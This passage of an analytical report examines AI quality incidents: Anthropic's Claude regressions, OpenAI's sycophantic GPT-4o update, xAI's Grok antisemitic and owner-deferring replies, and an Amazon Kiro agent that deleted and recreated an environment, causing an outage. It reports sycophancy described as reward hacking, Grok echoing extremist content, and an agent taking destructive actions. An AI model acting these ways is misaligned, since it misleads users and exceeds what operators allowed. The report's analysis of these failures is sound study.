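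Anthropic's earlier notices were less informative. On September 9, the company wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the longest-running bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from August 29. That may be a fair average for the month, but the notice did not mention that the share had reached 16% in one hour, or that almost a third of Claude Code users had encountered the fault.

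### "We never reduce model quality"

Anthropic writes in the postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and attributes the problems users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone".

This statement denies a design choice that many users suspected Anthropic of making, which was to quietly serve a cheaper version of Claude at busy times because it was short of computing power. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) raised that possibility, noting that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on August 28. It also called for the company to publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic's postmortem gave several percentages and dates, but no change logs or records of demand.

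The denial is about intentions, although the word doesn't appear in it. Read literally, it is hard to reconcile with what happened on August 29, when a change in how Anthropic distributed its server load made answers worse for many people. Anthropic had been more careful in its September 9 notice, where it wrote that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand "or other factors".

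The sentence also does not exclude changes that save money and damage quality by accident. In a notice of August 29, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it often changes its systems to improve efficiency and throughput, always intending to keep the same quality. Two of the three faults involved features meant to make Claude run faster. Using an approximate ranking was a design choice, although the compiler bug that made it harmful was not.

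An outsider could test part of the claim by sending Claude the same problems at busy and quiet hours. The tester would need about 6,500 runs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 78%, at the usual 5% significance level. Sticky routing would make the test harder still, because it might send every run from one account to the same server.

Finding a difference in quality would not show whether it was deliberate. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and batches usually grow when traffic is heavy. Quality could therefore fall at busy hours without anyone intending it. To tell a policy from a bug, someone would have to read the internal change records and configuration files, which only Anthropic or an auditor with its permission can do. Anthropic's denial is consistent with everything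 it has published, but readers have to trust the company about its intent.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. On April 23 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again names three causes. All three were in the harness and its settings rather than the model's weights, though only one was a bug in the ordinary sense. Anthropic found that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected.

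On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks, and it let customers do more within their usage limits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most stayed on the default, and many complained that Claude felt less intelligent. The company restored high effort on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The change was a design choice, and Anthropic knew beforehand that it would lower intelligence.

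Anthropic introduced the bug on March 26 as part of another deliberate change. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each action. Anthropic's servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an idle hour, the cached text is gone and the servers must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which resuming a 900,000-token conversation would use up a significant share of a customer's allowance.

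Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user came back to such a session, but a coding error repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cached text useless, so a change designed to save customers' allowances probably used them up faster. The error had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test before Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

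The last cause was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, tends to write at length, a disposition that helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

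That instruction was also a design choice, though Anthropic did not foresee the damage. Like OpenAI's goblin instruction to Codex, it suppressed a habit without changing the weights. Anthropic's experiment with the prompt is good causal evidence because it compared the same model with and without the suspect line. The company does not report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

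Anthropic mostly separates bugs from decisions in the detailed part of its account. It calls only the repeated deletion a bug, and it promises gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might trade away intelligence, which address bad decisions more than coding errors. The opening summary blurs the distinction. In it, the company calls all three causes "issues" and, just before listing them, writes, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Yet it had knowingly chosen a default that scored lower in its own tests. Both can be true only if "our models" means the weights and the API, and not the product that people were complaining about.

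Anthropic is also inconsistent about why it deleted old reasoning. The summary gives the purpose as reducing latency, while the detailed section emphasizes the cost to users of resuming a session. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company really wanted to cut its own costs. The same change could serve all three purposes, and the account doesn't show which was decisive. According to InfoQ, Anthropic did tell Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

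Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation did not appear until about seven weeks after the first change. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that the company's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

This time outsiders had their own records. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. She could tell from the logs that the behavior had changed, but not which of Anthropic's changes was responsible. Another user reported that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis,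 but this is weak evidence because the script targeted five problems at once.

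## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update: a tendency produced by training choices

OpenAI's update changed GPT-4o's weights, whereas Anthropic's serving faults did not change Claude's. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained almost at once that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former federal technology officials, describes a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

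AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or those people's interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained it twice that week.

### Two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It wrote that, while trying to improve ChatGPT's default personality, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. That points to a training choice, but OpenAI did not identify any particular change. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of how it teaches its models. It did not discuss its tests or why it had approved the release.

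Three days later, OpenAI gave a much more specific explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also admitted that some of its testers had had doubts.

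Willison had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post named after OpenAI's second statement, Willison (2025) compared that statement to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The comparison is fair, but "bug" is the wrong word because, as far as anyone has reported, the training software rewarded answers that users liked, as OpenAI had built it to do.

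### How a new reward can flip the preferred answer

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its models' responses on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Each signal makes up a share of the total score, so adding one reduces the influence of the others unless OpenAI compensates.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal cafe. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on a signal that predicts thumbs-up ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share *w* of the total, then

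total = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score.

| Share of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The preferred answer changes from the honest one to the flattering one when *w* passes about 43%. The primary signal still favors honesty by the same margin, but it no longer determines the result. Over many thousands of conversations, training then makes the model more flattering in general, including in conversations unrelated to cafes.

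The example also explains how each change could have looked beneficial individually, as OpenAI said. If two changes each moved 25% of the total toward whatever pleases users, an engineer who tested either one alone would still find the honest answer ahead, but the two together would put the flattering answer ahead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, so the example shows only that OpenAI's account is coherent.

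Georgetown Law classifies the episode as reward hacking. That fits, since OpenAI collected the ratings to find out which answers were good, and the model received high ratings partly for being agreeable.

### The decision to launch

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions and safety evaluations, and experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The model generally did well on the test questions and users seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no model had to pass a sycophancy test before launch.

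OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers despite some unfavorable impressions of the update. On May 2, the company wrote that this "was the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports some details that the company had left out. The update was known internally as HH. In A/B tests, users preferred its answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

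This is difficult to square with OpenAI's claim on May 2 that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Perhaps the company was counting only formal test reports. Even so, its readers would have pictured a vague unease among testers, when the team whose job was to judge the model's tone had apparently identified the problem by name. OpenAI also listed usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but it explained the launch by saying that users liked the model and left out that they returned more often. Returning users are a commercial goal as well as a sign of quality. (A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.)

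The omission also matters for the remedy. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. But whether users come back daily is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and HH did well on it.

OpenAI said it missed the problem because it had expected a fairly subtle update and because no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. It also said it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because a year earlier people had used ChatGPT much less for such advice. That last reason is the weakest. In March, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, people had written to chief executive Sam Altman about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. The previous fall, OpenAI and MIT had studied 981 people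 who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Both were reasons to test for sycophancy before April, though neither proved that the update would be harmful.

### How good the evidence is for each cause

Together, the two statements describe a disposition, the training choice that strengthened it and a management decision to release the update anyway. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

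It is hard to dispute that GPT-4o had a disposition to flatter, since it did so with many users and on many subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic, so the model was acting against its developer's stated intent. A lack of skill doesn't explain why it praised bad ideas. The flattery therefore counts as a misaligned disposition, although OpenAI did not use the term. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the update gives a measured rate of sycophancy before, during or after it, though the company disclosed more about its models' habit of mentioning goblins.

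OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as having "more balanced" behavior. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic as well. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. If the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery already present in March.

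Research on other models suggests that sycophancy has causes beyond a single reward signal. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model (one that had only been pretrained) already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. These results support OpenAI's general claim that post-training can produce sycophancy, but they are not evidence about the thumbs signal in particular.

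The evidence for the thumbs signal's role comes mostly from OpenAI, which called its account an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The Times reports that several internal teams examined what went into HH and blamed the heavy weighting of exchanges that users had liked. This supports OpenAI's account, but it comes from inside the same company. The obvious experiment would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, but OpenAI has not published one.

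Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Neither of OpenAI's statements lists this as a cause, although the company did change the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, as a stopgap before the rollback. OpenAI later observed that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does, so the prompt is unlikely to have been the main cause, though it could still have contributed.

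OpenAI also wrote that memory, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a person, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research on other companies' models found a fairly large effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports, based on two weeks of real interactions from 38 people, that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

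Of the three causes, the management decision is the best supported. OpenAI admitted it against its own interest, and employees independently described the same conflict between the metrics and the testers' judgments. It is also the only cause that depended on no technical discovery, since people at the company knew about the objections before releasing the model.

### What became of the promises

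On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

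At the end of July, a Georgetown Law brief criticized OpenAI for publishing only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranging for anyone to verify them. Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the release, what score a model needed to pass, and how OpenAI had told users that it now considered the answers they had been receiving a safety concern. It also noted departures from OpenAI's safety teams and reports of shortened safety testing in the months before the update. Those facts make a rushed release more plausible, but no public evidence connects them to the decision about HH. In a follow-up that November, Georgetown Law (2025) called for independent audits and public disclosure.

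OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with its next major model on August 7, describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Outside experts had told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies train their models, and this fix came closer to that than a rollback or a new system prompt.

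Soon afterwards, users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's announcement of the change, which said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had neither announced its small April update nor tested it for sycophancy.

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing less about sycophancy. The contents of *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August system card for new default ChatGPT models, list no sycophancy evaluation, though the card does cover emotional reliance. OpenAI may still run such a test privately. Anthropic continued to publish a sycophancy score. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's automated audit and its predecessor 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

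The August card is also the best public evidence of how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policies, a significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the disparity, as it had in nearly the same words in May in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

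Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI disclosed the bad result, and it had looked for harmful replies to real users instead of relying on whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the version of ChatGPT OpenAI had released in May. But the company had committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good, and in August it let good online results outweigh a bad proxy measurement. Because OpenAI never published a threshold, outsiders can't determine whether it broke that commitment.

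### Sycophancy in later models

By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 was a large improvement. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. One reason for caution is that OpenAI had trained the model against a sycophancy score, and a model can learn to avoid whatever a particular grader detects. OpenAI does not explain how far the evaluation differed from the score used in training.

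Outside tests found a smaller but real improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT pushed back more and was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Between an earlier test in August and the paper's test in October 2025, GPT-4o barely changed, while the balance of good and bad behavior in GPT-5 reversed. A single measurement may therefore be a poor guide to how the product behaves a few months later.

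*PersistBench* (2026) tested sycophancy in models that had stored memories of the user. On the first attempt, GPT-4o failed 69.5% of cases and GPT-5.2 failed 36%. Over three attempts, GPT-5.2 failed at least once in 59% of cases. That figure would have been about 74% if failures had been independent and equally likely in every case, so they were concentrated in particular cases.

The trend across the industry is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. They found that every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated older experiments on 20 models released up to September 2026. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had largely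 disappeared, but the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, for which the GPT-4o update was mainly notorious, had grown stronger.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want to be flattered. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic. Participants rated that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. These results seem to conflict with the A/B tests that favored HH. But the ordinary version was already sycophantic, so people may like some flattery and dislike more of it. Someone choosing an investment also probably wants different things from a chatbot than someone who talks to it for hours every night.

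Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

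## xAI's Grok: an employee, old code and the model itself

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to its own training choices. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed two public failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to instructions that should not have reached the model. It promised to change the model itself only in a third case. Grok is available as a private chatbot and as @grok, a bot that replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. The bot has its own system prompt and reads the posts it is replying to.

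### An unauthorized change

On May 14, 2025, @grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement quoted by Gruber (2025), xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Gruber complained that this wording hid who had made the change. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but it did not name the employee or say how the prompt had changed. Grok generated replies saying that its prompt required it to accept the genocide story as real, but chatbots often invent such details.

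The diagnosis is still plausible. The bot kept returning to one subject in all sorts of conversations and seemed normal again the next day. A line in a prompt can easily cause that, whereas a change in the weights would be unlikely to come and go so fast. But the employee can't be the whole cause. Whoever the person was, xAI had an operational failure, because one person was able to rewrite a public bot's instructions in the middle of the night without anyone's approval.

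In a similar incident in February, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem.

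After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review, constant monitoring and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also blamed the unauthorized change for a later answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. It isn't obvious why an instruction about South Africa would have that effect, and outsiders can't check without seeing the altered text. In July, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, still asked what the new checks were.

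### Old instructions in new code

By then @grok had failed much more seriously. On July 8 it posted antisemitic replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent rape stories at users' request. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes one reply in which Grok recommended Hitler as the historical figure best suited to "deal with" Jewish people.

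xAI's explanation changed over the next four days. Its first statement mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". Musk then said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. On July 12, xAI published a detailed account, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. xAI wrote that the root cause was an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot", which was "independent of the underlying language model".

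At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to xAI, the update began adding deprecated instructions to the model's prompt. Most of the eleven lines were mundane, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI removed parts of the prompt to find the cause, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code, and identified three lines as responsible. They instructed the bot to be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people; to reflect the tone and context of the post; and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the lines and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior.

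This was a much better account than the one in May, because xAI published the wording it blamed. Evidence from the private version of Grok also supports it. xAI wrote that no other service was affected, and Gold notes in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still use the private chatbot while the public bot was frozen, so something particular to the bot on X must have mattered. But xAI did not publish how often the bot posted extremist replies with and without each line, or how many runs it had tried.

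Willison found that the line about bluntness appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's account that the line came from old code. It also means that the GitHub page, xAI's most visible remedy after May, did not show all the instructions given to the bot. xAI had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but in July a software update introduced the bad instructions instead.

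Some of the trouble also began before the night of July 7, when the code that xAI blamed went live, so that code can't have caused all of it. On July 4, Musk announced that his team had improved Grok "significantly". By Sunday, July 6, a news site had reported that the bot was repeating an antisemitic trope about Jewish executives in Hollywood, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. In June, eWeek reports, the bot had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, though two replies a month apart could differ by chance. xAI had also been changing the official prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

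### Whether the prompt was enough

The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" may well describe accurately where the faulty update was, but xAI's evidence doesn't show that the model played no part in the bot's praise of Hitler. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. Somebody at xAI had once written them to make the bot livelier, which was a design choice, and the update that revived them was an operational failure. But it was the model that turned "be blunt and match the tone" into Nazi propaganda, and a different model given the same text might only have been rude.

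Removing lines from Grok's prompt can't rule this out. In a hypothetical test, researchers send 1,000 provocative posts to Grok and to another model, with and without the old instructions, and count the extremist replies.

| | Without the old instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 50 |
| Another model | 1 | 2 |

Removing the instructions from Grok cuts the count from 50 to 1, and keeping them but swapping the model cuts it from 50 to 2. An engineer who ran only the first test would blame the instructions, while one who ran only the second would blame Grok. Both would be right, because the failure needs both the bad instructions and a susceptible model.

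*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in models that sometimes identified as Hitler after researchers fine-tuned them (gave them extra training). With no system prompt, they did so in 31% of cases. The harmless prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 69%, and a prompt to adopt an unexpected character lowered it to zero. An investigator who deleted the "be funny" line would see the rate fall by more than half and might blame the line, although the remaining 31% came from the training. The zero is just as misleading, because the model's weights were the same in every case.

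Two commentators suspected Grok's training at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *No, Grok, No* that adding the published line about politically incorrect claims to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Neither had run a test, and both commented before xAI published the deprecated instructions, which pushed the bot harder than the line they had seen.

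### An experiment that would settle it

To run the experiment, researchers would need the model that was running on July 8, the full text it received, and saved copies of the threads it answered. They would give the same text and threads to models from several other companies. They would then run Grok on those threads with other prompts, including its ordinary one and some new ones that reword the instructions to be blunt and match tone.

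If the other models also praised Hitler, xAI's explanation would hold up. If only Grok did, and did so under several differently worded prompts, the old instructions would have triggered a disposition that was already in the model. If Grok failed only with the exact July wording, the result would fall between these two, because the model would be fragile only to that wording. If Grok failed 5% of the time, a hundred runs would almost certainly include at least one failure. Showing that another model fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

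The saved threads matter because the situation on X changed by the hour. Early on July 8, the bot praised Hitler when baited, then condemned him when asked to follow up. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* suggests that its worst replies attracted the most attention from users, and that the bot then read their posts and took on the role more fully. If so, the audience was part of the cause, which would help explain why the private chatbot, which had no such audience, stayed normal.

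Outsiders can no longer run the whole experiment. The bot was probably running Grok 3 on July 8, since xAI did not release Grok 4 until July 9. Researchers could still query Grok 3 in February 2026 but no longer can, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). xAI presumably still has the weights.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the various system prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, the prompts had moved more than half the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, was much more neutral. Prompts therefore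 have a strong effect on Grok, though not always the intended one. However, the Times measured political slant, not extremism, and did not try xAI's prompts on other companies' models.

Other researchers have put the same questions to several models, with mixed results. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models and found Grok the worst at countering antisemitic and extremist claims, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford*. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a smaller comparison in which five models reached the same verdict on nine of ten polarizing statements, and Grok was not an outlier.

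A test by the security firm SplxAI bears more directly on the July claim. CyberScoop reports that SplxAI attacked models that had no system prompt. GPT-4o scored 18% for safety and Grok 4 scored 0.42%. If Grok depends on its prompt for nearly all its restraint, a bad prompt will do more damage to Grok than to a model with restraint trained into its weights. This evidence is indirect, because Grok 4 was not the model behind the July 8 posts and SplxAI did not use the deprecated instructions. But it still makes it more likely that the prompt and the model caused the posts together than that the prompt did so alone.

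### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts about it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily also found that Grok looked up Musk's views only on certain questions. The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with a table of arguments.

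xAI explained the searches on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, but it knows that xAI made it, so it looks for what the company or Musk has said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI did not use the word, but this describes a disposition. The evidence for it is the best of the three cases, because the searches appeared in the model's logs and outsiders could repeat them. xAI's account of the motive relies on reasoning that the model wrote out, which is less trustworthy, but the difference between "you" and "one" fits it well.

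xAI again responded by changing the prompt, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Like OpenAI's goblin instruction, the new instruction could hide the tendency without removing it. A developer also wrote in a comment in the prompt, which The Decoder reported on July 13, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Only a day earlier, xAI had described the antisemitic posts as having nothing to do with the model. In its July 15 statement, xAI mentioned changes to the prompts and continued monitoring, but no retraining.

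That statement also describes an aftereffect of July 8. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and answered with that name. xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for the original posts, but the posts had become so well known that they misled the next model. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

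### Later explanations

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that, after the July apology, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that Grok had empirical evidence for them. xAI kept a milder, official version of one of the instructions it had blamed, which suggests that it objected to the old wording more than to the aim.

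In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, at one point ranking him above Jesus Christ in morality. Musk wrote on X that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the chatbot (MobileSyrup, 2025). In July, too, he had first blamed users for leading the model on. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward and that Musk did not explain what was adversarial about them. A model that tends to defer to its owner would give such answers without any manipulation. The July prompt change had addressed a different symptom, Grok's habit of adopting Musk's opinions, so the two episodes need not share a cause.

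There is better evidence that Grok still adapts to the person it is talking to. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* ran the same scripted conversations on several assistants in July 2026. Only Grok, by then version 4.3, changed its answers about guns according to the user's views on abortion. This is far milder than echoing hate speech, and Grok's behavior differed considerably between versions 3 and 4.3, so it may not be the same tendency. Outsiders also can't tell whether xAI intended it.

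SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Its filing for a stock market listing warned investors that some of Grok's modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. In those modes, at least, harshness is a feature the company chose to sell. The company listed lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny among the possible consequences, Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports.

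## Amazon and Replit: blaming the user or the permissions when a coding agent deletes something

xAI blamed an unnamed employee for one of Grok's failures. Amazon also blamed its own staff when a newspaper linked an outage to Kiro, the coding agent it launched in July 2025. Amazon sells Kiro to customers and encourages its own engineers to use it. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the company wants 80% of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week.

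### Two accounts of a December outage

According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report of February 19, 2026, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", the software and settings that the system ran on. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

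Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the fault was a misconfigured role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can use.

Both sides agree that an interruption in December affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, and that somebody had more access than they should have had. Amazon also accepts that an AI tool was involved, since it told the Financial Times that this was a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not give its length or dispute the figure of 13 hours.

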